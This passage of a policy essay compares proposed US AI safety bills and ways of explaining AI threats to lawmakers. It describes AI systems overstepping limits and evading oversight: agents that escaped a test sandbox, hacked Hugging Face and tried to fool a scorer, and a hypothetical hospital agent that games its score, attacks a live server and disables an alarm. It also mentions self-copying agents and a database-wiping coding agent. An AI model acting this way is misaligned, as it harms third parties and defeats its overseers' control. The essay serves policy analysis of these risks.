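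A very large attack could also qualify under the clause on unintended conduct. The clause refers to "a developer or operator", which could mean that it is enough for one of them not to have intended the conduct. A criminal attack that killed ten people would then qualify whatever the criminal's role. The phrase could also mean that neither of them intended it, in which case the answer again depends on who the operator is.

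The sponsors said their bill would deal with misuse. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and that the bill addresses the problems behind both that episode and the break-in. But the bill would probably not have replaced the June order, because the secretary can issue an emergency order only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred", whereas the Amazon researchers had found a weakness and reported it. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend risky accounts, but it doesn't clearly let the secretary order suspensions before an incident.

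The press release blurs this limit by saying that the secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, likewise described a power to act on "a credible risk". But the bill mentions credible risk only as a factor to consider when writing rules about companies' technical abilities.

Timing can't explain this gap, because the June order came a month before the draft. Of the mismatches in these policies, this one is the most likely to involve confusion, because the sponsors claimed that a power designed mainly for unintended behaviour would also deal with a failure of safeguards against hackers. But they may have grouped the two cases because Washington had no clear procedure in either for ordering a company to switch off a model, and the bill would create one. That would be a sensible reason,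 and the mismatch would then be the result of careless drafting and an overconfident press release.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

The bill's exemption for testing makes sense. Developers deliberately put models in situations meant to elicit deception or disobedience, and a company might run fewer tests if it had to report an incident each time a model deceived or disobeyed. California's SB 53 has a similar exemption for deception. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also taking part in a test, so the exemption might cover attacks like that one.

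The simplest reading of the exemption excludes the break-in. OpenAI said it happened "during an internal evaluation", and an evaluation in which tens of thousands of agents work through set exercises is surely structured testing. The exemption doesn't mention tests that go wrong.

On the other reading, the test ended, for legal purposes, when the agents left their sandbox. The bill's definition requires red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment", and the agents were no longer in one. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", but lawyers often read a general phrase like this as covering only things similar to the specific one before it, and an uncontrolled attack on another company's servers is not much like red-teaming.

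The break-in would then probably be a covered incident. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not set, which makes the break-in a loss-of-control scenario. It might also count as concealment, since the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, though a company could argue that a scorer is not a monitoring mechanism.

The second reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. But OpenAI's lawyers could make a reasonable argument for the first reading, and a secretary with only hours to act would not want to resolve that dispute beforehand. One more sentence in the bill could remove the ambiguity by ending the exemption when a system affects computers outside the test.

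The draft's date explains why that sentence is missing. The printed text is stamped 13 July, the day after the attack appears to have ended and before the public knew about it. The drafters were writing an exemption for ordinary tests and could not have known that the attack would begin in one. Ten days later the sponsors presented the bill as a response to the attack. They had strong political reasons to do so and little time to check the wording, so haste explains the mismatch better than confusion does.

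Even on the second reading, an emergency order would have come late, because OpenAI didn't know at first that the agents were its own. The 15-day report and the duty to preserve a model's weights and records after an order would have been more useful, because they could help investigators.

Some of the bill's supporters acknowledged its limits. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, praised the emergency powers but said more work was needed on superintelligent AI.

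### Four more proposals

Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day that Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. By early December, Trahan had revised that act, Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September.

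| Proposal | Main tools | Where it fits best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluations and a power to block dangerous models | Dangers that show up in evaluations, from users or from the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Misuse by the public | A model can do harm before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability, limits on growth | All three threats, to some extent | Most measures start after 18 months |
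| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Loss of control | Careless use of existing models |

Hashim and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The proposals differ in when the regulator gets involved. The timing matters more for loss of control than for misuse because, as MIRI pointed out in 2024, a model that acts on its own can do harm before its release.

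The mismatch between policy and threat is clearest in Schiff's proposal. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he warned of developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents", obviously referring to that summer's events. A licence to release a model would have come too late to stop those agents.

Schiff doesn't seem to have been confused about this, because the same article recommends independent monitors inside AI companies, which would address the danger much better. Legislators may also find it easier to win votes for a release licence than for a new practice, since the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, according to Hashim and colleagues.

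The SAFE AI draft links the break-in to its remedies more closely. Sara Jacobs of California, one of its sponsors, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. An evaluator on site might have objected when OpenAI kept testing despite its own security warnings, though there is no guarantee of that.

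Other parts of the draft address different threats. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, which suits accidents such as the one in July. It is less clear whether they would have to pay for a criminal's attack, since that again depends on whose intent counts. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, which is what people who fear a loss of control worry about most.

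The draft's timing is its worst mismatch with the threats. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even sponsors who understood every threat might have accepted that delay, because a new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards, and the sponsors needed Republican support but had only one Republican with them, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

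Sanders and Casar went furthest on loss of control. According to a November 2026 article in *Reason*, their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objects in its headline that this would criminalise existing AI, so the bill may, like Lieu's, have too broad a trigger. A ban on future systems would do little to protect a hospital from a contractor who misuses an ordinary agent. That is an omission only if the bill is meant to cover every AI risk, and nothing in its title implies that it is.

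### Votes, lobbyists and a draft from Anthropic

The need for votes influenced the FRONTIER Act from the start. Its core came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte and Trahan that combined new federal duties for developers with a three-year freeze on some state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The freeze would have applied to state laws specific to developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That could have included SB 53, which requires reports of models that deceive their developers. The sponsors might have understood the threat of loss of control and still weakened a defence against it to reach an agreement.

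A similar bargain may explain why accidents got less attention. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a draft, apparently the same one, that focused on developers of frontier models and left out most companies that only use them, so the hospital's contractor would probably have had no new duties. Drafters who had watched earlier, broader bills fail had good reason to keep thousands of ordinary businesses out of this one.

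By December, none of the three bills for a new regulator would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Obernolte's name was no longer on the FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking.

Safety groups had pushed for this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked them not to override strong state laws (ARI, 2026). In the same letter, they mentioned "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models" and asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that month, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", LaCasse reports.

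A confidential bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers in the autumn is the best evidence that a policy can fit a threat badly even when its drafters have not confused one risk with another. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

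The list separates loss of control from misuse, but the threat must be imminent in either case, a requirement that suits misuse better. Police who find a terrorist with a pathogen and a plan can say that an attack is imminent. When a model has evaded its developer's controls, often nobody can predict what it will do next or how soon. The Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far short of the threshold unless officials could show that something much worse was about to follow.

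Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and blames the company's business interests. Anthropic replied that the draft contained sensible policies the company had advocated since June. Ignorance is not a plausible reason for the draft's contents, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had explained the difference between misuse and autonomous models to the Senate three years earlier.

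## Which explanations help officials keep the threats apart

Anthropic's draft bill shows that people who understand the threats can still write a trigger that suits only one of them, so a better explanation would not fix every policy, though it might help an official notice the mismatch. Researchers and advocates have offered officials many ways to think about the threats, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them helps an official tell one threat from another. In theory, the two quick questions that best separate the threats are whether a person intended the harm and whether people can still stop the system. An official who has to write a rule also needs to trace the steps that led to the harm.

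### One agent, six explanations

The hospital's maintenance agent makes a good test case if it behaves slightly worse than before. Suppose the contractor scores the agent by how many security weaknesses it finds. The agent works out that a server is live, attacks it anyway to raise its score, and turns off an alarm that would have alerted the staff. Six hours later a technician notices and shuts the agent down within a minute. Under the definitions used here, this is an accident caused by misalignment.

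| Explanation | What it makes clear | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by intent | No person wanted the attack, so screening customers would not have prevented it | Whether people could still stop the agent |
| Degrees of lost control | Stopping the agent was easy and cheap | Why the agent attacked |
| Tracing the steps | The scoring, the access and the alarm each offered a chance to prevent the attack | Which threat this was |
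| "Accident risk" | The contractor needed better testing, although there was no villain | The agent worked against the staff |
| Brakes | Staff need a way to stop the agent | Someone has to notice the attack first |
| Skynet | A system can act against people without orders | It doesn't need to hate anyone |

Sorting by intent is the easiest of these to explain. RAND's participants did something similar when they chose a response according to the suspected attacker. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, also sorted by intent at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, when he warned of risks from "malicious actors misusing AI models" and from "the models themselves". That month, his government announced its renamed AI Security Institute with a list of risks that were all forms of misuse. Kyle's warning is another reason not to read that list as a sign of confusion.

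Intent is a confusing term because it sounds like something only a mind can have. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI who briefs UK parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025) that people sometimes assume a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. An official who assumes this, and who doesn't believe software can be evil, may conclude that a person must have told the agent to turn off the alarm. The post's simple answer is that a system can work out that its developer's preferred strategy is not the best one for its own goal. The maintenance agent turned off the alarm because the alarm was keeping it from getting a higher score.

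### How much control, and for how long?

Sorting by intent puts this agent and the escaped agents in the same category, since nobody intended either attack. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research offer a scale that separates them. It has three bands (deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control) based on *severity*, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence*, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

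To set the boundaries between their categories, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They classed eight of these as bounded loss of control and the other four, which all ended in human extinction, as strict. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, far above their $1.4 billion threshold, which they adapted from one that US security agencies set in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance. They therefore argue that a deviation, which falls below the threshold, shouldn't count as loss of control.

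The maintenance agent's behavior is clearly a deviation. So are two real cases, one in which a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, and another in which an OpenAI agent bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The EU Code's definition, read literally, could cover both cases. An official who knew the term "deviation" would be less likely to put them in the same category as human extinction.

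But the scale works less well for a case that officials would badly want to catch early. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used each scenario's economic cost for both measures. Suppose an agent has copied itself around the world and nobody can stop it, but it has done little damage so far. It has done too little damage to count as a bounded loss of control, yet it is too hard to contain to count as a deviation. The difficulty of stopping a system is a better guide than its economic cost for telling an accident from a loss of control.

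Other industries use "loss of control" in different senses, which is a likely source of misunderstanding. Carmakers use it for a skid, and nuclear regulators can use it for a missing radioactive source. In US defence documents it can mean that an adversary has taken over a weapon. A defence official might therefore think "loss of control" is a kind of misuse, when the speaker means a system that nobody controls, not even an adversary.

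Stix and colleagues warn that the lack of a shared definition could cause false alarms that make people sceptical of the real threat, and could make early signs harder to recognise. Both effects seem plausible, especially given how many ordinary faults the AI Kill Switch Act would count as loss of control. But these are predictions, because Stix and colleagues did not study officials who had made either mistake.

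### Tracing the steps to the harm

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to study dangers without first categorizing them. They list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what and how each controller learns what is happening. They then look for actions, missing actions and delays that could lead to a loss.

For the maintenance agent, they would ask who chose the scoring rule, who gave the agent access to live servers, why it could change the alarm and why the technician took six hours to notice. Each answer suggests a different repair. They can also use the method to find dangers when no single part is broken. In this case, the agent raised its score, as it was trained to, and the server carried out commands from a user with valid permissions.

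Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They based the company on what real developers have published about their safeguards. The published material identified nobody responsible for four important tasks, including pausing or restricting the agent and reporting incidents. It identified someone who could expand the agent's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it. It also allowed a 30-minute monitoring delay, which may be far too long for an agent that works quickly.

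Regulators could use findings like these to decide what to ask a company. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, however, that real companies may have assigned the missing tasks without saying so publicly, and that another team of analysts might have drawn a different diagram.

The method is much worse at keeping threats apart, because engineers developed it for another purpose. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* classifies any system that leaves its safe limits as having lost control, so every accident is a loss of control. Engineers can also use the same analysis for attacks by outsiders. One hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list, safeguards too weak for the model's real abilities, could lead to the loss of company secrets or of human control over the company's code.

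Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control more narrowly, as a situation in which people can no longer reliably halt or reverse an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This is still easier to meet than the International AI Safety Report's definition. The maintenance agent's case might meet their definition if a patient died during the six hours.

The STAMP/STPA framework also leaves out alignment. An analyst who followed it could remove the agent's access to live servers without asking why it would attack one. That may be enough for a hospital, but the developer would still be selling the same agent to other customers.

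### Industrial accidents, brakes and Skynet

A shorter explanation is to call misalignment an accident risk. *Proposal*, a forum post, recommends this and compares the danger to an accident with heavy machinery. It imagines a conversation in which Alice keeps assuming Bob is worried about misuse. In a second version, Bob says "accident risk", and Alice thinks of car crashes and asks about laboratory testing. The post puts the chance that Alice will look further into the subject at about 10% in the first version and 30% in the second. The writer invented these numbers, so they are evidence only of what the writer expects.

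For the maintenance agent, the label has most of the benefits claimed in the post. It directs attention to the contractor's testing, so nobody has to look for a criminal. It also encourages a useful habit from heavy industry, where safety inspectors require more than good intentions and an expert's clever plan.

Apart from the dispute over blame, the label "accident" has two drawbacks. First, it suggests a machine that breaks, not one that switches off the alarm. One commenter on the post thought "war" would describe an extreme case better, because the danger would come from what the system chose to do after the initial mistake. Second, the label merges accidents with loss of control. If misalignment is always an accident risk, the escaped agents and the maintenance agent belong in the same category, although a technician can stop only the maintenance agent. An official who had learned to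 say "accident" instead of "misuse" would still have to ask whether anyone could turn the system off.

Analogies have similar problems. Blumenthal spoke of safety brakes in 2023, and the AI Kill Switch Act is based on much the same idea. A driver usually knows when to brake, but the technician didn't know for six hours that there was anything to stop. A brake also only has to stop one car, while stopping an AI agent may leave copies of it running.

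The example of Skynet separates loss of control from misuse, because nobody in the films orders the machine to attack humanity. But it encourages people to look for hatred and to dismiss the danger when they find none. Malo Bourgon of MIRI gave senators a better comparison in December 2023, when he pointed out that humans have driven many other species to extinction without being hostile to them. The maintenance agent was not hostile to the patients either. But his comparison fits the agent poorly in one respect, because it suggests a catastrophe and the agent only disrupted the hospital for a morning.

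Bridges, medicines and aircraft are safer comparisons, and ControlAI uses all three to argue that developers should have to prove a system safe before they sell it. These comparisons support testing against any threat, so they do little to help officials distinguish misuse, accidents and loss of control. They can also use up a short meeting, because officials may start discussing the comparison instead of AI.

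### An experiment with 7,300 legislative offices

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the only experiment on officials among these sources. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who also worked on the 2021 survey of state legislators, partnered with an AI think tank to send emails about AI to roughly 7,300 state legislative offices.

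Schiff and Schiff assigned six versions of the email at random. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they emphasised economic and international competition or social and ethical effects. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

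*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports in its abstract that, compared with the control version, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. (The later article for general readers gives about 30% for stories.) The economic and ethical versions did equally well. Offices responded more in better-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

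These are relative increases in attention, and a click doesn't show what the reader learned. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. His arrest was an accident under the definitions used here, but a legislator could easily have read it as police misusing the technology. Another story was about competition between the United States and China. Neither story required readers to think about systems that escape human control.

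The experiment is still useful to people who brief officials, because it suggests they lose nothing by opening with a story. To find out whether the story helps officials separate the threats, researchers would have to give them different explanations at random, describe a new incident and ask them which safeguard would have prevented it. Researchers might struggle to find enough participants. Very few state legislators answered the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, and a test with right and wrong answers would probably put off more.

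### What advocates report from their briefings

ControlAI has the largest set of recent briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports 140 introductory meetings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. Of the 140, 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

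The group measured success by whether parliamentarians would support a public statement. About one in three of the first 70 or so agreed, and the total had passed 100 by February 2026. García Martínez calls this public support a verifiable signal that "they understand the issue". It at least shows that they were willing to be associated with a warning about extinction, which staff and MPs had told the group nobody would sign.

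Support is much weaker evidence of understanding. The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation, but it doesn't explain how the harm would happen. A member who feared that terrorists would use a very capable model could sign it as readily as one who feared a model no one could control. Most supporters had probably heard about loss of control in their briefing, but ControlAI doesn't report asking them to explain it afterwards. Some joined through colleagues, and others after constituents wrote to them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum assessment, attributes roughly five to ten supporters to more than 10,000 emails from the public. It too counts supporters and proposed amendments but doesn't assess what anyone understood.

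When García Martínez describes loss of control in briefings, some listeners assume that an engineer must have programmed the AI system to behave that way. They are surprised to hear that nobody programs a model to deceive its users or resist being shut down. This belief could lead them to mistake misalignment for misuse, because they would look for the person who gave the instruction. It could also make the problem seem easy to fix, because they would expect an engineer to be able to delete the code responsible.

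García Martínez answers with the phrase "grown, not built", meaning that a model learns from data and developers don't write its behaviour line by line. This explains how the maintenance agent could turn off an alarm without an instruction in its code to do so. The phrase is more promising than a general warning about extinction because it addresses the mistake directly. However, García Martínez says only that the confusion came up "sometimes", and there is no count of how many people had it or lost it after the explanation.

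In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Another American advocate, whom García Martínez quotes, met a representative in February 2025 who did not know that people can't simply read how a large language model works. People in at least five offices were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Of these two gaps in knowledge, only the one about how models work has much bearing on loss of control.

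Orpheus had played down loss of control in meetings with congressional staff in 2023. In a comment on the leticiagarcia post two years later, Orpheus considered it less important to convince people that AI has big risks than to explain that some of the biggest come from loss of control, which people rarely have to consider with other technologies. Orpheus also increasingly met policymakers who understood the problem at least a little and were more confused about solutions.

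Written material for officials varies as much as the meetings. *AI Safety Briefing*, a 2026 handout for congressional offices, begins with superintelligence, then reports in one sentence that AI systems have escaped secure environments, deceived researchers and "crossed bioweapons-relevant thresholds". The first two are warning signs for loss of control, while the third is mainly about what a person could do with the model. A busy reader could repeat Blumenthal's mistake of July 2023 and think that superintelligent AI is dangerous because it will make a virus. A briefing by the House of Lords Library, which serves members of all parties, mentions privacy, bias, misinformation and cyber security in its background and then makes the mistake less likely by adding one line, a separate heading for loss of control.

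### A briefing book with the right question

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is an eight-page briefing book from 2026 that the Federation of American Scientists produced through a project with the Future of Life Institute. It starts with three views of AI: hype, a possible superintelligence, or a powerful but normal technology. It then uses a formula from national security in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence.

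The formula suits an attack by a criminal or a government. *Threat* means "who acts and why", *vulnerability* means where a system could fail or be manipulated or misused, and *consequence* means what happens next. The maintenance agent fits less neatly because no hostile person acted, so an official might leave the threat category empty and file everything under vulnerability. The escaped agents could count as a threat if an official sees them as the attacker, or as a vulnerability if the official sees them as the failure.

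The book's main example, cyberattacks, has the same bias. It describes how AI helps people who already have malicious intent, and mentions attacks beyond human control only as something the "superintelligence camp" might worry about. This makes loss of control look like one side's opinion about the future, so an official who sees AI as a normal technology could feel free to ignore it. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders, and officials had to deal with that whatever their view of superintelligence.

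The most useful part of the book is a list of five questions for officials to ask anyone who proposes a policy. One is whether the relevant actor is a human, a human working with AI or an autonomous system. Another is which kind of risk the person is mainly worried about, such as accident, adversarial misuse or losing control. If Blumenthal had asked Altman that in May 2023, Altman would have found it harder to reply only that the technology could "go quite wrong".

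The book doesn't define the three kinds of risk or match its recommendations to them. It proposes layers of measures, including better testing, early-warning indicators, stronger defences and plans for recovering from failures. It says that some reduce threats and others reduce vulnerability or consequences, but doesn't specify which do which. Layers are sensible when nobody knows what will go wrong first, but an official with money for only two of them would need more help choosing.

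### The case for strict separation

In their October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues recommend keeping an "analytical separation" between misuse and loss of control, both because the two threats need different defences and because agencies have to divide their money and staff between them. An agency that overestimates loss of control may neglect harms that are easier to measure, and one that underestimates it may prepare too late. An agency with only one estimate for both threats can't correct either error.

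A single estimate could hide large differences in the evidence about loss of control. Three researchers independently rated the studies for each of eight properties that might contribute to it, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments that mostly pointed the same way. Autonomous replication had only two studies, with opposing results. A regulator who knew only that the evidence on "dangerous AI" was mixed would not know which of these properties to test next.

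Keeping the threats apart also makes it easier to notice when a bill would apply under the wrong conditions. Someone who checks the bill against each threat in turn will ask how a requirement that risk be "imminent" would apply to a model that has evaded its developer, or how a release licence would help with a model that nobody has released.

Uuk and colleagues did not test whether officials who separate the threats make better decisions. Their argument is about how to assess evidence, and an agency could keep separate files on the two threats and still choose poor remedies for both. Three of the six researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, though a campaigner would be unlikely to choose a verdict of "weakly plausible".

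### The case for keeping them together

Threats can combine, and if officials separate them too strictly, no office might take responsibility for the combinations. Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control could enable both cyberattacks and the production of weapons. Suppose an escaped agent offers to help a terrorist make a pathogen in return for rented servers. An office that monitors human customers and an office that monitors runaway systems might each assume the case belonged to the other. The two offices therefore have good reason to share information, but they would still need different measures to stop the terrorist and the agent.

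A second objection is that officials could spend the time it takes to sort threats on defences that work against several of them. The hospital should patch its server whoever or whatever might attack it, and some tests of models also help against more than one threat. For measures like these, officials can safely treat the threats together, and insisting on perfect categories would only cause delay.

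The political objection, that separating the threats could lose support, is harder to answer. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing a campaign to have superintelligence formally recognised as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading it through ControlAI. People with quite different fears can support a statement about "security", and one that spelled out a single route to disaster might have attracted fewer of them. Similarly, Jacobson and colleagues found that in early American AI policy, people who defined the problem differently were at first able to compromise.

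Such a coalition may break up when a law is drafted. ControlAI wants a ban on developing superintelligence, which would do little about criminals who use existing models. Supporters who signed because they feared those criminals might want something else, such as tighter access to models or more money for cyber defence. They would discover the disagreement only when the bill was harder to change.

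García Martínez advises campaigners to protect the essential parts of a policy and not to lose the whole policy over a minor one. A broad title or preamble is minor by that standard. The condition that triggers the policy's requirements is essential, so drafters need to check it separately against misuse, accidents and loss of control, even if their supporters never do.
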